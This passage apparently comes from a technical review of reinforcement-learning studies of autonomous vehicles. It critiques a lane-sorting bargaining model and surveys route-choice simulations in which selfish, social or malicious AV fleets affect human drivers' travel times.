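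Research on simpler games has found both outcomes. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that in symmetric games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, training an agent on the assumption that its opponent mirrors its policy is equivalent to training with shared rewards. Ordinary Q-learning makes no such assumption, but *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that Q-learners still move from constant defection to cooperation, provided they start with optimistic estimates. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), agents trained by a different method against copies of themselves cooperated reliably only when cooperation was the better choice whatever the other player did.

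The outcome can even depend on the algorithm's learning rates. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, studied very large populations using a single Q-learning algorithm with two learning rates, one for the values of actions and one for the estimated behaviour of the population. If the population estimate changes slowly, the agent learns its best reply to a fixed population, which leads to a Nash equilibrium. If the estimate changes quickly, the agent in effect evaluates a policy as though everyone followed it, which leads to the social optimum. The reward formula is the same in both cases, so vehicles trained with a self-interested reward may not learn to behave as independent, self-interested vehicles would.

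*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence of what might happen with several companies. Weng and Lee trained 900 agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid, and averaged the results over 30 training seeds. When all the agents shared one deep Q-network, cooperation was high if they explored little and collapsed as they explored more. Weng and Lee then divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation was much lower from the start, so they had to lower the threshold for collapse from 55 per cent to 15, but strong exploration reduced cooperation by less.

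Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a single round of the road-share game but not of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the drop may not carry over to traffic. It still suggests that a result for one fleet needs checking with several. Yamaguchi found that shared networks are also sensitive to small design choices. Agents in that study had to reach a common goal on a grid, and they coordinated well only when the grid was small and sparsely populated. When Yamaguchi removed each agent's identifying number, the coordinated state no longer appeared.

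Separate networks are feasible, at least on a small scale. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues gave each self-interested agent its own deep Q-network in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They found that conflict could arise from competition over shared resources, a category that includes road space.

The shared network only partly removes the bargaining model's assumption that a whole class acts as one player. Each AV decides from what it can observe nearby, which improves on a single bid for the whole class. But all the AVs change their policy together, so the simulation does not show that an AV would keep to the pattern if it could learn independently.

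Chen and colleagues recognise that AVs from different manufacturers may behave differently, and propose studying several classes of AV. They also suggest federated learning, in which each vehicle trains on its own data and sends only its network's parameters to a central aggregator. This would protect the data, but the usual form of federated learning again produces one common model, so it would not test whether independent AVs reach the same state. Training two or three separate networks on the same ring would test this better.

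### Who received the surplus

Chen and colleagues estimate that HVs received 64.84 per cent of the cooperation surplus and AVs 35.16 per cent. They fitted the surplus split factor λ as in the freeway study, but to the average simulated speed at each combination of HV and AV density. The mean errors were 3.50 for HVs and 2.70 for AVs. The paper gives no unit for these errors, though the freeway study used miles per hour.

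The new errors exceed the gains that the theory predicts, even if the errors are also in miles per hour. In the worked example, separation with this split speeds up the HVs by 2.1 mph and the AVs by 1.7 mph. If the errors are in metres per second, they are several times these gains.

Random errors in the predicted speeds, even large ones, would largely cancel out over many combinations of density. Systematic errors are more serious because λ has so little effect on those speeds. In the worked example, reducing λ from 0.65 to 0.50 makes the HVs about 0.5 mph slower and the AVs about 0.7 mph faster. A bias of that size in the model could make an even split look like one that gives the HVs nearly two thirds.

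The model is biased towards predicting too large a surplus. In the simulation, an AV keeps a longer time gap behind an HV, but its length and standstill gap stay the same. Chen and colleagues represent this by making the AV's entire spacing 25 per cent longer, including those two parts. In the worked example, this raises the predicted surplus from 3.6 to 5.0 per cent, which is more than the simulated headways can provide. The fitted λ partly compensates for the difference.

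The fitting procedure adds to the doubt because it gives every combination of densities the same weight, however few observations it has. The paper reports neither a confidence interval nor the cross-validation that Chen and colleagues used for the freeway data. The procedure also restricts λ to values between 0 and 1, so whenever there is a surplus, the model gives neither class less road than it needs to match its mixed speed. The finding that AVs took 35 per cent of the gain is therefore compatible with AVs having gained nothing, and in some conditions they were slower than in the baseline.

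The claim that HVs benefited more also confuses road space with speed. HVs keep longer headways, so they need more of the surplus to achieve the same increase in speed. With the spacing rule of the worked example, both classes drive equally fast when the HVs' share of the surplus is:

λ = 1.5ρ₁ / (1.5ρ₁ + 1.0ρ₂)

This is 82 per cent when a quarter of the vehicles are AVs, 60 per cent when half are, and 33 per cent when three quarters are. A constant split of 65 per cent would favour the HVs at the highest AV share but leave them slower than the AVs at the lowest. It is also close to the 60 per cent that would result, with equal numbers of AVs and HVs, if vehicles moved to whichever lane was faster without bargaining.

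Chen and colleagues suggest that AVs took less because their passengers already enjoy other benefits, such as free time and less stress, and so care less about going faster. That cannot explain a simulated result, because the reward contains only speed and the lane-change penalty. They also interpret the symmetry of the fitting error around λ as a sign that both classes adapt equally well to a different split, but the HVs follow a fixed rule.

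Chen and colleagues then use the fitted model as the benchmark for the simulation. They compare maps of speed and flow at different densities and find that the two agree closely, which they take as support for collective rationality. Much of that agreement was bound to occur, because the model uses the same car-following formula as the simulation and its one free parameter comes from the simulated speeds. Speed would fall with density in both, whether or not the classes cooperated. The maps of improvement over the baseline are a more demanding comparison, and they agree less closely.

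A simulation can show who benefits directly, without λ, from the average change in speed for each class in each of the twelve conditions, with its uncertainty over repeated training runs.

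## What moves the simulated traffic into or out of the cooperative state

Vehicles on the simulated ring road have to sort themselves one lane change at a time, whereas in the bargaining game a whole class moves at once. Chen and colleagues propose that a feedback loop between AVs and human drivers causes this sorting. The two classes do drift apart in their runs, but several other causes could produce the same drift, and the runs cannot show which cause is responsible.

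### The proposed feedback loop

The loop starts with the lane-change penalty, which makes AVs change lanes less often. A lane change disturbs both the lane a vehicle leaves and the one it enters, so other vehicles can move more easily when AVs stay in their lanes. The speed term in the reward also encourages AVs to form platoons (groups that follow each other closely) and keep to their preferred lanes. HVs respond by changing lanes more often in search of better positions. This changes the traffic that the AVs observe, which affects their next decisions. AVs and HVs end up separated if each round strengthens the pattern; otherwise, they stay mixed.

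AVs could adapt to the traffic pattern during training or during a run. In training, a new pattern changes the Q-values, so the AVs can come to prefer different lanes. In the evaluation runs, they use a trained network and only react to their surroundings. That network receives the AV's lane number, so it may have learned that the left lane is usually fast. If so, the AVs would head left in every run whatever the HVs did, and the separation would come from training rather than from feedback during the run.

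The loop also needs something to keep HVs out of the lanes that AVs have made faster, since an HV gains speed there just as an AV does. HVs may stay out because platoons are hard to enter, a possibility Chen and colleagues do not discuss. At 18 metres per second, an AV leaves a gap of about 20 metres behind another AV, while an HV leaves about 29 metres behind another HV. A 5-metre car that moved into the shorter gap would have less than half a second of clearance at each end. If HVs often turned down such gaps, each AV that joined a platoon would make its lane harder to enter, which would reinforce the loop. Counting how often HVs try and fail to merge into platoons would test this.

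### Lane changes and lane positions

Chen and colleagues compared the average number of lane changes per vehicle in each evaluation run with the baseline. With learning, AVs changed lanes significantly less and HVs significantly more. The drop among AVs is weak evidence for the loop because the reward penalizes them for every lane change. The rise among HVs is more informative because their rule stayed the same, but it could still mean only that they found more openings.

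One run, with 40 vehicles per mile of lane (about 75 on the ring), shows how the positions developed. Three quarters of the vehicles were AVs.

- At 100 seconds, all the vehicles had just loaded and the classes were evenly spread over the three lanes.
- At 451 seconds, speeds and spacings had settled. AVs had begun to occupy the middle and left lanes, more HVs had moved to the right lane, and the platoons were still small.
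- At 600 seconds, the AVs still held their lanes and had formed larger platoons, while the HVs continued to try different lanes.
- At 1,200 seconds, the classes were mostly in separate lanes but shared the middle one, where the AVs travelled in platoons apart from the HVs.

Traffic passed the study's test for equilibrium at 451 seconds, long before the sorting was finished. The published speeds are averages over a 600-second window after equilibrium. If that window opened at 451 seconds, it closed at 1,051, and the averages include a long period of partial sorting. Speeds in the last few minutes might be higher than the published averages.

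The HVs may drift to the right simply because of SUMO's keep-right setting. In reply to a question from Sanghvi (2022) on SUMO's mailing list, the simulator's developer Jakob Erdmann warned that this setting "definitely introduces a bias in lane usage". He also mentioned a bias towards overtaking on the left. Erdmann designed the lane-changing rule that the HVs follow. In the baseline, both classes use this rule, so the setting biases both towards the right. Once the AVs learn their own policy, it biases only the HVs. The HVs would then collect in the right lane and leave more of the other two lanes to the AVs, even if the AVs had learned nothing useful. Chen and colleagues do not mention switching the setting off.

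### Measuring how far the classes have sorted

A few screenshots of one run can't show whether sorting is typical, so Chen and colleagues constructed a metric of spatial organisation with two parts. One part measures how much the AVs benefit from platooning:

B = (N_p − n_p) / N_AV

N_AV is the number of AVs, N_p is the number of AVs in platoons, and n_p is the number of platoons. Subtracting n_p excludes each platoon's leader, which benefits least, and favours a few long platoons over many short ones.

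The other part is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Chen and colleagues divide each of the three lanes into ten cells. If p_k is the fraction of all AVs that are in cell k, and q_k is the fraction of all HVs there, the distance is:

H = (1/√2) · √[ Σ (√p_k − √q_k)² ]

H is 0 if both classes are distributed identically and 1 if they never share a cell. The full metric is M = 0.5B + H, so it cannot exceed 1.5.

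Suppose a three-lane road has 12 AVs and 6 HVs, and each lane is one cell. At first each lane has 4 AVs and 2 HVs, so H is 0. Four of the AVs travel in two pairs, so B is (4 − 2)/12 = 0.17 and M is 0.08. Later the left lane has 7 AVs, the middle lane has 5 AVs and 1 HV, and the right lane has 5 HVs, so H is 0.86. Ten of the AVs are now in two platoons, so B is (10 − 2)/12 = 0.67 and M is 1.19, an improvement of about 1.1.

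In the simulations, M was generally higher than in the baseline, and the difference grew over time. The exception was the condition with the lowest density and the fewest AVs (25 vehicles per mile of lane, a quarter of them AVs). Chen and colleagues explain that drivers there have plenty of room and do not need to organise. This explanation is reasonable, but it undermines the claim that all twelve conditions reached collective rationality, because collective rationality requires a separated equilibrium and unorganised traffic is not in one.

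The metric makes sorting harder to detect at low density. In the emptiest condition, 12 AVs and 35 HVs leave many of the 30 cells without one class or the other, so H is roughly 0.7 even if every vehicle is placed at random. At the highest density and AV share, with 98 AVs and 32 HVs, it is roughly 0.5. Subtracting the baseline removes this starting level, but H can rise by only about 0.3 in the emptiest condition, compared with about 0.5 in the fullest. This limit may explain part of the exception.

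Another problem is that the definition of a platoon, taken literally, would exclude AVs that are following each other steadily. An AV counts as a member if its spacing is at most 1 second of travel plus 1 metre, which is 16 metres at 15 metres per second. Under the car-following model, an AV with an average top speed and the same 1-metre standstill gap would settle about 17 metres behind another AV. The study must therefore either have allowed some tolerance or have missed many platoons.

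### The link to the cooperation surplus

Chen and colleagues compared the improvement in M with the cooperation surplus that the bargaining model predicts for the same densities of AVs and HVs. They fitted a straight line, on which the surplus is 3.18 per cent when there is no improvement and rises by 2.34 percentage points for each unit of improvement. The correlation was 0.53, so the line accounts for about 28 per cent of the variance. They take this as support for the view that better spatial organisation leads to collective rationality.

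However, the model calculates the surplus in this comparison from the two densities alone, so it would be the same if no vehicle had ever changed lanes. The correlation therefore shows that traffic sorted itself more where the model predicts a larger gain, but not that sorting made any vehicles faster. Comparing the improvement in M with the change in each class's speed would test that.

Density could also produce the correlation by itself. With equal numbers of AVs and HVs, and every vehicle given its class's average top speed, the fitted model's surplus rises from about 3.2 per cent at the lowest simulated density to 5.1 per cent at the highest. The ceiling on H also rises with density. Chen and colleagues' plot shows sparse traffic mostly in the lower left and dense traffic in the upper right. The link would be more convincing if it also held among observations with the same density. They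 report a p-value of 0, but this doesn't rule out density as the cause, and observations taken moments apart in the same run are far from independent.

### Which causes the simulations varied

The twelve conditions differ only in density and AV share.

| Possible cause | Varied? | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Yes | 25, 40, 55 and 70 vehicles per mile of lane |
| AV share | Yes | 25, 50 and 75% |
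| Type sensitivity | No | AVs keep 0.25 s more behind HVs than behind AVs |
| Lane-change penalty | No | Part of the reward in every condition |
| HVs' response | No | SUMO's built-in rule throughout |

**Density** has the clearest effect. Sorting developed except when traffic was at its lightest and there were few AVs. Chen and colleagues did not simulate fully congested traffic, so their results do not show at what density sorting would stop in heavy traffic.

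The effect of **AV share** is harder to read. The gain in peak flow was greatest when half the vehicles were AVs, as the bargaining model predicts, but steps of 25 percentage points are too coarse to locate a threshold. There may not even be one. Chung and colleagues simulated repeated lane-changing encounters with payoffs estimated from recorded traffic, and cooperative behaviour increased over time whatever the AV share. (By cooperative they mean a gentler way of carrying out a lane change, not sorting by class.)

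**Type sensitivity** is essential in theory, because without it there is no surplus to share. The simulation assumes that only AVs have it, but real drivers may also respond to the type of vehicle ahead. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator with different shares of automated trucks. They concluded that models should let human car-following depend on the type of vehicle ahead and vary between drivers. Chung and colleagues also cite an analysis of recorded traffic in which people kept shorter headways behind AVs than behind other human drivers. If the simulated HVs kept 1.25 seconds behind AVs instead of 1.5, the two unlike pairs would need no more room than the two like pairs, and the surplus would disappear. At 1.75 seconds, the surplus would nearly double.

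The **lane-change penalty** is the strongest alternative to the proposed mechanism. Chung and colleagues describe simulations by Tanimoto and others in which some drivers always stay in their lane and others change lanes to get ahead. At moderate densities, the choice between these strategies was a Prisoner's Dilemma, with changing lanes as the uncooperative option. In such a dilemma, a penalty for changing lanes would improve traffic without any sorting by class. It would do this by changing the AVs' payoffs, not by leading them to a better equilibrium.

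This explanation would also fit the speed results. In a dilemma of this kind, those who hold back do worse than those who don't. The AVs in the simulation held back and were up to 4 per cent slower than in the baseline, while the HVs changed lanes more and were at most 1 per cent slower. If separation were the main cause, both classes should have become faster. The evidence is only suggestive, because the differences are small and their uncertainty is unknown.

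**The HVs' response** is half of the feedback loop between AVs and HVs, yet all the HVs follow one fixed lane-changing rule. A different rule might make them compete for the AVs' lanes or ignore the AVs. Chen and colleagues propose learning a more human lane-changing model from recorded traffic, which would show whether the result depends on the fixed rule.

### What could break up the separated state

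The hypothesis allows traffic to end up mixed, but Chen and colleagues classify all twelve conditions as successes, so they have no clear failure to compare them with. They also have no run in which traffic separated and then mixed again, though other simulations suggest what might cause that.

Long blocks of AVs can make traffic less stable. Lyu and colleagues simulated lines of 100 vehicles with car-following behaviour calibrated on recorded AVs and human drivers. At the 95th percentile of their runs, a disturbance grew by the end of the line to about 3.5 times its original size at 10 metres per second, about 1.4 times at 20, and less than 1.05 times at 30. Disturbances generally grew most when AVs were numerous and clustered, because neighbouring AVs amplified the same slow oscillations. Alternating AVs with human-driven vehicles partly interrupted this amplification.

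Clustering still raised the maximum flow at medium and high speeds. But once density rose past the point of maximum flow, flow fell more sharply in traffic with many clustered AVs, and waves of slow traffic kept travelling back around the ring. A separated state might therefore work well until density passes a critical point and then fail quickly. Lyu and colleagues did not model lane changes, so they could not observe whether the classes would mix again afterwards.

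Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, found a tipping point of this kind by varying the share of cars whose target speed was set by a language model. They ran up to 22 cars on a single-lane ring 230 metres long, at several fixed densities. At 95.7 vehicles per kilometre, stop-and-go waves appeared once 5 of the 22 cars (about 23 per cent) used the language model. The critical share was higher in lighter traffic, and at 43.5 vehicles per kilometre there was no transition. The highest density on Chen and colleagues' ring was close to that, so their runs may not have reached the range where such waves occur. The comparison is loose because Qi and Guan's cars could not overtake and had a very different controller.

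According to *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), Van Arem and colleagues warned in 2006 that unrestricted platoon growth could also harm safety. The spatial organisation metric is highest when a single platoon contains every AV, so a high score does not necessarily mean better traffic.

### Runs that would separate the causes

The most direct test would switch the penalty and type sensitivity on and off independently. This requires four versions of each condition, and the published simulations include only the one with both on. Making the AVs stay 1 second behind every vehicle, in both the learning run and a new baseline, would remove type sensitivity.

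If sorting and the gain in flow both disappeared without type sensitivity but survived without the penalty, that would support the bargaining model's explanation. If the gain instead survived without type sensitivity but disappeared without the penalty, fewer lane changes would be the more likely cause. If the gain shrank in both cases, the fourth version would show whether the two causes add up or depend on each other.

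A separate run could start with the usual sorting reversed, so that the AVs are on the right and the HVs on the left. If they stayed there, ongoing feedback between the classes would be a good explanation, because each class would be holding its lanes in response to the other. If the AVs moved back to the left, a lane preference learned in training or SUMO's lane bias would be more likely. Repeating the run with keep-right and the overtaking bias switched off would help distinguish these two explanations.

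To look for a tipping point, researchers could turn HVs into AVs a few at a time during a run and then turn them back. If the traffic separated when the AV share rose to 40 per cent but stayed separated until the share fell to 25 per cent, it would have two stable states between those shares, and its history would determine which one it was in. The bargaining model similarly allows both good and bad equilibria at the same density. The experiment would need one network that could handle every AV share, whereas Chen and colleagues trained a new one for each condition.

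A deliberate platooning rule would be a useful benchmark for all of these runs. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (Mu, Avedisov and Moradipari, 2025) gave connected AVs a strategic lane-changing rule for forming platoons. The rule notably improved the AVs' performance when between 6 and 60 per cent of vehicles were connected, without harming traffic overall. If learning AVs do no better than AVs with such a rule, a manufacturer could choose the rule because it is easier to inspect.

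### The disagreement with the freeway data

Chen and colleagues found the opposite relation to density on Interstate 80, where the calculated surplus was larger and cooperative snapshots were more common in lighter traffic. They attributed this to drivers finding it harder to change lanes as a road fills up. For the simulation, they argued that drivers in light traffic have no need to organise. Neither paper reconciles the two results.

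Both explanations could be right, because the studies cover different ranges of density. The simulation covers 15 to 43 vehicles per kilometre of lane, while the freeway's average spacing of 14.8 metres corresponds to about 68. With the simulated headways, equal numbers of AVs and HVs, and average top speeds, the surplus is about 2.5 per cent at 15 vehicles per kilometre, 3.4 per cent at 34 and 2.5 per cent at 68. It is small in light traffic because there are few vehicles to rearrange, and it shrinks in heavy traffic as vehicles slow down. Cooperation might therefore peak at intermediate densities, rising with density across most of the simulated range and falling with density on the freeway.

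This is conjecture, and it does not explain the freeway study's surplus figures. That study's model scales whole spacings rather than time gaps, so type sensitivity does not weaken at low speed. The floor in its fitted curve for cars could also produce the decline with density by itself.

On the freeway, where every driver was human, lane changes were most frequent in cooperative snapshots. In the simulation, HVs also changed lanes more when traffic became organised, but AVs changed lanes less. The penalty may explain why the AVs differed from the freeway drivers, who faced none.

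Vehicle turnover may also matter. A vehicle crossed the filmed section in about a minute and a half, so new arrivals had to keep sorting themselves. On the ring, the same vehicles drove for 20 minutes and could stop changing lanes once they had found a good position. If this explanation is right, lane changes on the ring should become rarer as M rises. Chen and colleagues could check this with their existing data.

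The freeway study also identified cooperation from speeds alone, whereas the simulation's evidence for the mechanism comes from positions. Chen and colleagues could apply the freeway's speed test to every simulated snapshot and check whether it identifies those in which the classes are sorted. They could also calculate the Hellinger distance for the cars and trucks on Interstate 80, though with only one or two trucks in view they would have to pool many snapshots. If the speed test's results did not match the positions even in the simulation, the 13.83 per cent of freeway snapshots that passed the test would be weak evidence of separation.

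## Simulations of route choice, where selfish learning can harm human drivers

Human drivers often get slower when AVs learn which roads to take, although they stayed about as fast as before when self-interested AVs learned to change lanes. Much of the evidence on route choice comes from a group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator behind several of the group's studies. The simulated AVs accelerate, brake and keep gaps exactly as human drivers do, so they affect traffic only through their choice of route.

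### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

Route choice is a congestion game, in which players choose among shared resources that get slower as more players use them. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, study a simple one. Every morning 1,000 drivers cross a city by road A, which is short but has little capacity, or road B, which is long but has more. If q_A drivers take road A and q_B take road B, the travel times in minutes are:

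t_A = 5 · [1 + (q_A/500)²]

t_B = 15 · [1 + (q_B/800)²]

In user equilibrium, nobody can save time by switching roads, so both roads take equally long. The system optimum is the split with the lowest total travel time. The table gives both, calculated from these formulas, along with a third case in which drivers also have personal tastes.

| | Drivers on A | Time on A (min) | Time on B (min) | Average (min) |
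|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 755 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Drivers with personal tastes | 670 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| System optimum | 597 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 14.8 |

At user equilibrium, one more car on road A adds 22.8 minutes to the other drivers' combined travel time, while one more on road B adds only 2.8. A driver who switched from A to B would arrive at practically the same time and save the others 20 minutes in total. Selfish drivers have no reason to switch, so the average travel time stays at 16.4 minutes when 14.8 is possible. The optimum is still not a Pareto improvement on any single day, because drivers on road B need 2.4 minutes longer than at user equilibrium, so all drivers would gain only if they took turns on the two roads.

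The middle row uses the logit formula, a standard model of human route choice. Jamróz and colleagues assume that each driver has a fixed preference for one road, typically worth several minutes of travel time. Some drivers therefore take road B even though it is slower, which leaves road A less crowded. Drivers who partly ignore travel time in this way travel faster on average than perfectly selfish drivers would. Their choices also keep road A 3.5 minutes faster than road B, and a better-informed vehicle can exploit this difference.

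### What a selfish fleet does to the other drivers

Suppose that 100 of the drivers join a fleet whose operator minimises the fleet's own total travel time. The operator sends all 100 cars down road A. If the remaining human drivers kept to their old roads, their average trip would get 3 per cent longer and the fleet's would get about 2 per cent shorter. If the human drivers adapt, some of them leave road A. By the same formulas, their average trip is then 1.5 per cent longer than before the fleet formed, and the fleet's is 5.5 per cent shorter. In total, the fleet then saves roughly 85 minutes a day and the human drivers lose roughly 210.

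Jamróz and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where human drivers updated their expectations every day. Small selfish fleets gained at the human drivers' expense, but above an AV share of about 25 per cent, both groups became faster, and the human drivers gained more. A large fleet slows itself down if it crowds road A, so its operator starts sending cars down road B. An operator in charge of every car would choose the system optimum. The benefit depends on central control, because AVs that each minimise their own travel time ignore the delay they cause one another.

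Fleets with other objectives had very different effects. While its share of traffic was small, a "social" fleet, which minimised everyone's total travel time, took the slower road, so its own vehicles lost time. A "malicious" fleet tried to slow human drivers as much as possible. When its share was large, it made traffic swing between the two roads from day to day, and everyone lost time, including the fleet.

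Malice might still be profitable for an operator. When Jamróz and colleagues let simulated drivers switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet, malicious fleets and those that gave up some of their own time to harm others tended to attract the most customers. In *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025) derive a related result for an operator that only wants as many customers as possible, when people differ in how much they like automated driving. The best strategy may then be to vary which roads the fleet crowds from day to day. The operator can reserve the clear roads for the customers who most need persuading, while independent drivers have to guess which roads will be clear. Even if independent drivers' average travel time stayed the same, they would have to leave earlier to be sure of arriving on time.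 This is a mathematical result for parallel roads, and no fleet is known to operate this way.

### Learning AVs in Ingolstadt and Provins

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of selfish learning. The test simulates 1,035 vehicles on the street network of Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 on that of Provins, France, again with SUMO. Each vehicle makes the same trip every day and chooses among four routes.

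For the first 300 days all the drivers are human and learn from experience. Some of them then switch to AVs, which make the same trips and choose from the same routes. The remaining human drivers stop learning and choose routes at random, with probabilities set by the habits they have formed. Each AV learns separately for 10,000 simulated days with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes choices more likely if they led to high rewards. Psarou and colleagues then measure travel times over another 100 days without learning.

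The reward of AV i is:

rᵢ = −eᵢ − β · mᵢ

Here eᵢ is the AV's own travel time and mᵢ is its marginal cost, the total travel time it adds for the other vehicles. To find mᵢ, the researchers rerun the day without that AV, keep everyone else's route and departure time the same, and add up the differences in the others' travel times. If the AV's trip takes 300 seconds and adds 200 seconds to the others' total, its reward is −300 when β is 0 and −320 when β is 0.1.

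With β at 0, human drivers became slower in both towns at every AV share tested, while AVs became faster than the drivers they had replaced. The table shows the results for Ingolstadt at an AV share of 40 per cent, as percentage changes from the period before AVs were introduced. Positive numbers mean shorter trips.

| AVs with the social term (β = 0.1) | HVs | AVs | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
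| None | −1.66 | +3.74 | +0.50 |
| All | −1.06 | +3.79 | +0.88 |
| The 40% with most impact | −1.25 | +3.78 | +0.76 |
| The 10% with most impact | −1.50 | +3.78 | +0.61 |
| A random 10% | −1.60 | +3.75 | +0.54 |

The average trip on this network takes 4.2 minutes, according to *URB*, a benchmark for route-learning algorithms (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025). For a trip of that length, these changes mean that selfish AVs add about 4 seconds to a human driver's trip and shorten their own by about 9 seconds.

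The social term removed just over a third of the human drivers' loss, so they were still slower than before AVs arrived. Psarou and colleagues stress that the AVs benefited too, which is possible because an AV's marginal cost includes the delay it causes other AVs. But the AVs' gain rose by only 0.05 percentage points, and the standard deviation across the three repetitions was about 0.7. That spread is almost the same in every row, so the repetitions may differ in the same way each time. Comparing them run by run would show whether the extra gain is real. It is safer to conclude that, at this weight, helping human drivers did not reduce the AVs' gain on average.

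When a random tenth of the AVs had the social term, these considerate AVs gained 3.45 per cent, compared with 3.78 per cent for the selfish rest. An owner who could choose the setting would therefore prefer the selfish one.

The rows for the AVs "with most impact" show the results of a test of a way to save computing time. A full calculation for 414 AVs over 10,000 days takes more than four million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues first sampled 800,000 combinations of route choices and ranked the AVs by how much total travel time varied with each one's choice. Applying the social term only to the top 40 per cent kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and needed about 40 per cent fewer simulations, even counting those used for the ranking.

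### Why a larger social weight can backfire

Doubling β to 0.2 in Ingolstadt helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and hurt the AVs by 1.3. Traffic as a whole then did slightly worse than with selfish AVs. In Provins, too, total travel time was longer with a weight of 1 than with smaller weights.

This is odd, because a weight of 1 should favour the shortest total travel time. With that weight, an AV's reward equals minus the total travel time of all vehicles, plus the others' travel times on a day without that AV, which it cannot influence. Any change of route that raises an AV's reward must therefore lower the total. Human drivers cannot have undone the benefit, since their habits were fixed. The AVs may have had trouble learning from a noisier reward, as removing one car can slightly change the timing of hundreds of trips. They may also have settled on a combination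 of routes that several AVs could have improved together but no single AV could improve alone.

Trouble with learning also seems the most likely explanation for a more extreme failure. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced 377 of 1,200 drivers in the small Hungarian town of Csömör with AVs, each with its own deep Q-network, and gave the AVs one of six objectives. The four objectives that included the AV's own travel time led to nearly the same result. AVs became 4.2 to 4.6 per cent faster, human drivers about 0.7 per cent slower, and traffic as a whole about 0.9 per cent faster.

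AVs with the "altruistic" objective had to minimise the average travel time of all vehicles around them. They became 23 per cent slower, human drivers became 0.3 per cent faster, and the overall average travel time got 7 per cent worse. One car has very little influence on an average over hundreds of trips, so that average gives an AV hardly any information about whether its choice was good. The marginal-cost reward in the later work deals with this by isolating each car's effect.

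Human drivers in Csömör started learning again after the AVs' initial training, and the losses above were measured at the end of this second learning period. Fixed habits therefore cannot be the only reason human drivers lose in these simulations, though they may make the loss in Ingolstadt look larger than it would be if drivers there could also adapt.

### AVs that fail to learn

The results so far mostly involve AVs that found good routes. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) showed that standard algorithms can fail even with 22 drivers and two roads. Drivers on the shorter road must yield where the roads meet. In one equilibrium, everyone takes the shorter road and the average trip lasts 53 seconds. In the other, everyone takes the longer road and the average is 66 seconds, but no driver gains by switching,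 because a lone driver on the shorter road would have to wait for the rest to pass.

Starting from the better equilibrium, a single AV quickly learned to take the same road as most drivers. Psarou and colleagues then let ten AVs learn at the same time. After thousands of simulated days, five of the seven algorithms had not settled, and their AVs still chose between the roads almost at random. With independent Q-learning, the average trip rose to 68 seconds, longer than in either equilibrium. The two algorithms that succeeded would have needed years of daily commuting to do so. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five AVs.

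Psarou and colleagues also let the human drivers switch roads with a probability of 10 per cent. The two successful algorithms then led traffic to the slower equilibrium. Random switching is a crude model of adaptation, but the result shows that learning can move traffic out of a good equilibrium as well as into one.

The algorithms also did poorly on larger networks. In the URB benchmark, none of four algorithms found better routes than human drivers in Provins or Ingolstadt at an AV share of 40 per cent. AVs in Ingolstadt took between 4.55 and 4.81 minutes, and choosing at random also took 4.81. Akman and colleagues write that human travel times rose in every case, but their figures for Ingolstadt show almost no change, so the AVs there mainly harmed themselves. The AVs in the 2026 study used a different algorithm and received estimates of the travel time on each route. They learned well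 enough to gain an advantage, and human drivers in Ingolstadt then clearly lost time.

In Saint-Arnoult, the smallest town in the benchmark, a simple rule also did better than most of the learning methods. The rule sends each AV down the route that would be fastest on empty roads. The AVs' average trip time fell from 3.15 to 3.01 minutes, while that of human drivers rose to about 3.25. The overall average did not change, so the AVs saved time only by making human drivers' trips longer.

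In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) returned to the two-road junction and added marginal cost to the AVs' reward. The AVs came close to the best solution after about 100 days. With deep Q-learning, the average trip took 57 seconds for AVs and 51 for human drivers, compared with 64 and 70 under selfish learning. The junction is a special case because everyone taking the short road is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum, so AVs sacrifice nothing by taking it. Adding marginal cost only makes it easier for each AV to learn what is already in its own interest.

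The two states differ in Saint-Arnoult, and the benefit was much smaller. With 10 AVs among 111 drivers, the social term reduced the total travel time of all vehicles by 5 seconds out of more than 27,000. Six of the ten AVs had shorter travel times, but one car accounted for most of the group's gain.

### When altruistic AVs lower total travel time

Simulated AVs may perform poorly because they have not learned well. Yi and Wei avoid this problem by analysing equilibria directly, with selfish human drivers and AVs that minimise everyone's total travel time. If a road carries flow f and takes time t(f), an AV compares routes using t(f) + f · t′(f) for that road, where the second term is the delay the AV causes others.

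Altruistic AVs make no difference if all routes take equally long when empty. In Yi and Wei's formula, travel time is the time the road takes when empty plus a congestion term that grows with a power of the flow. Altruistic AVs also count the delay they cause others, which multiplies the congestion term by the same factor on every road and doesn't change the empty-road time. If the empty-road times are equal, altruistic and selfish drivers therefore rank the routes in the same order. Altruism can help in the two-road example only because the empty-road times differ, at 5 and 15 minutes.

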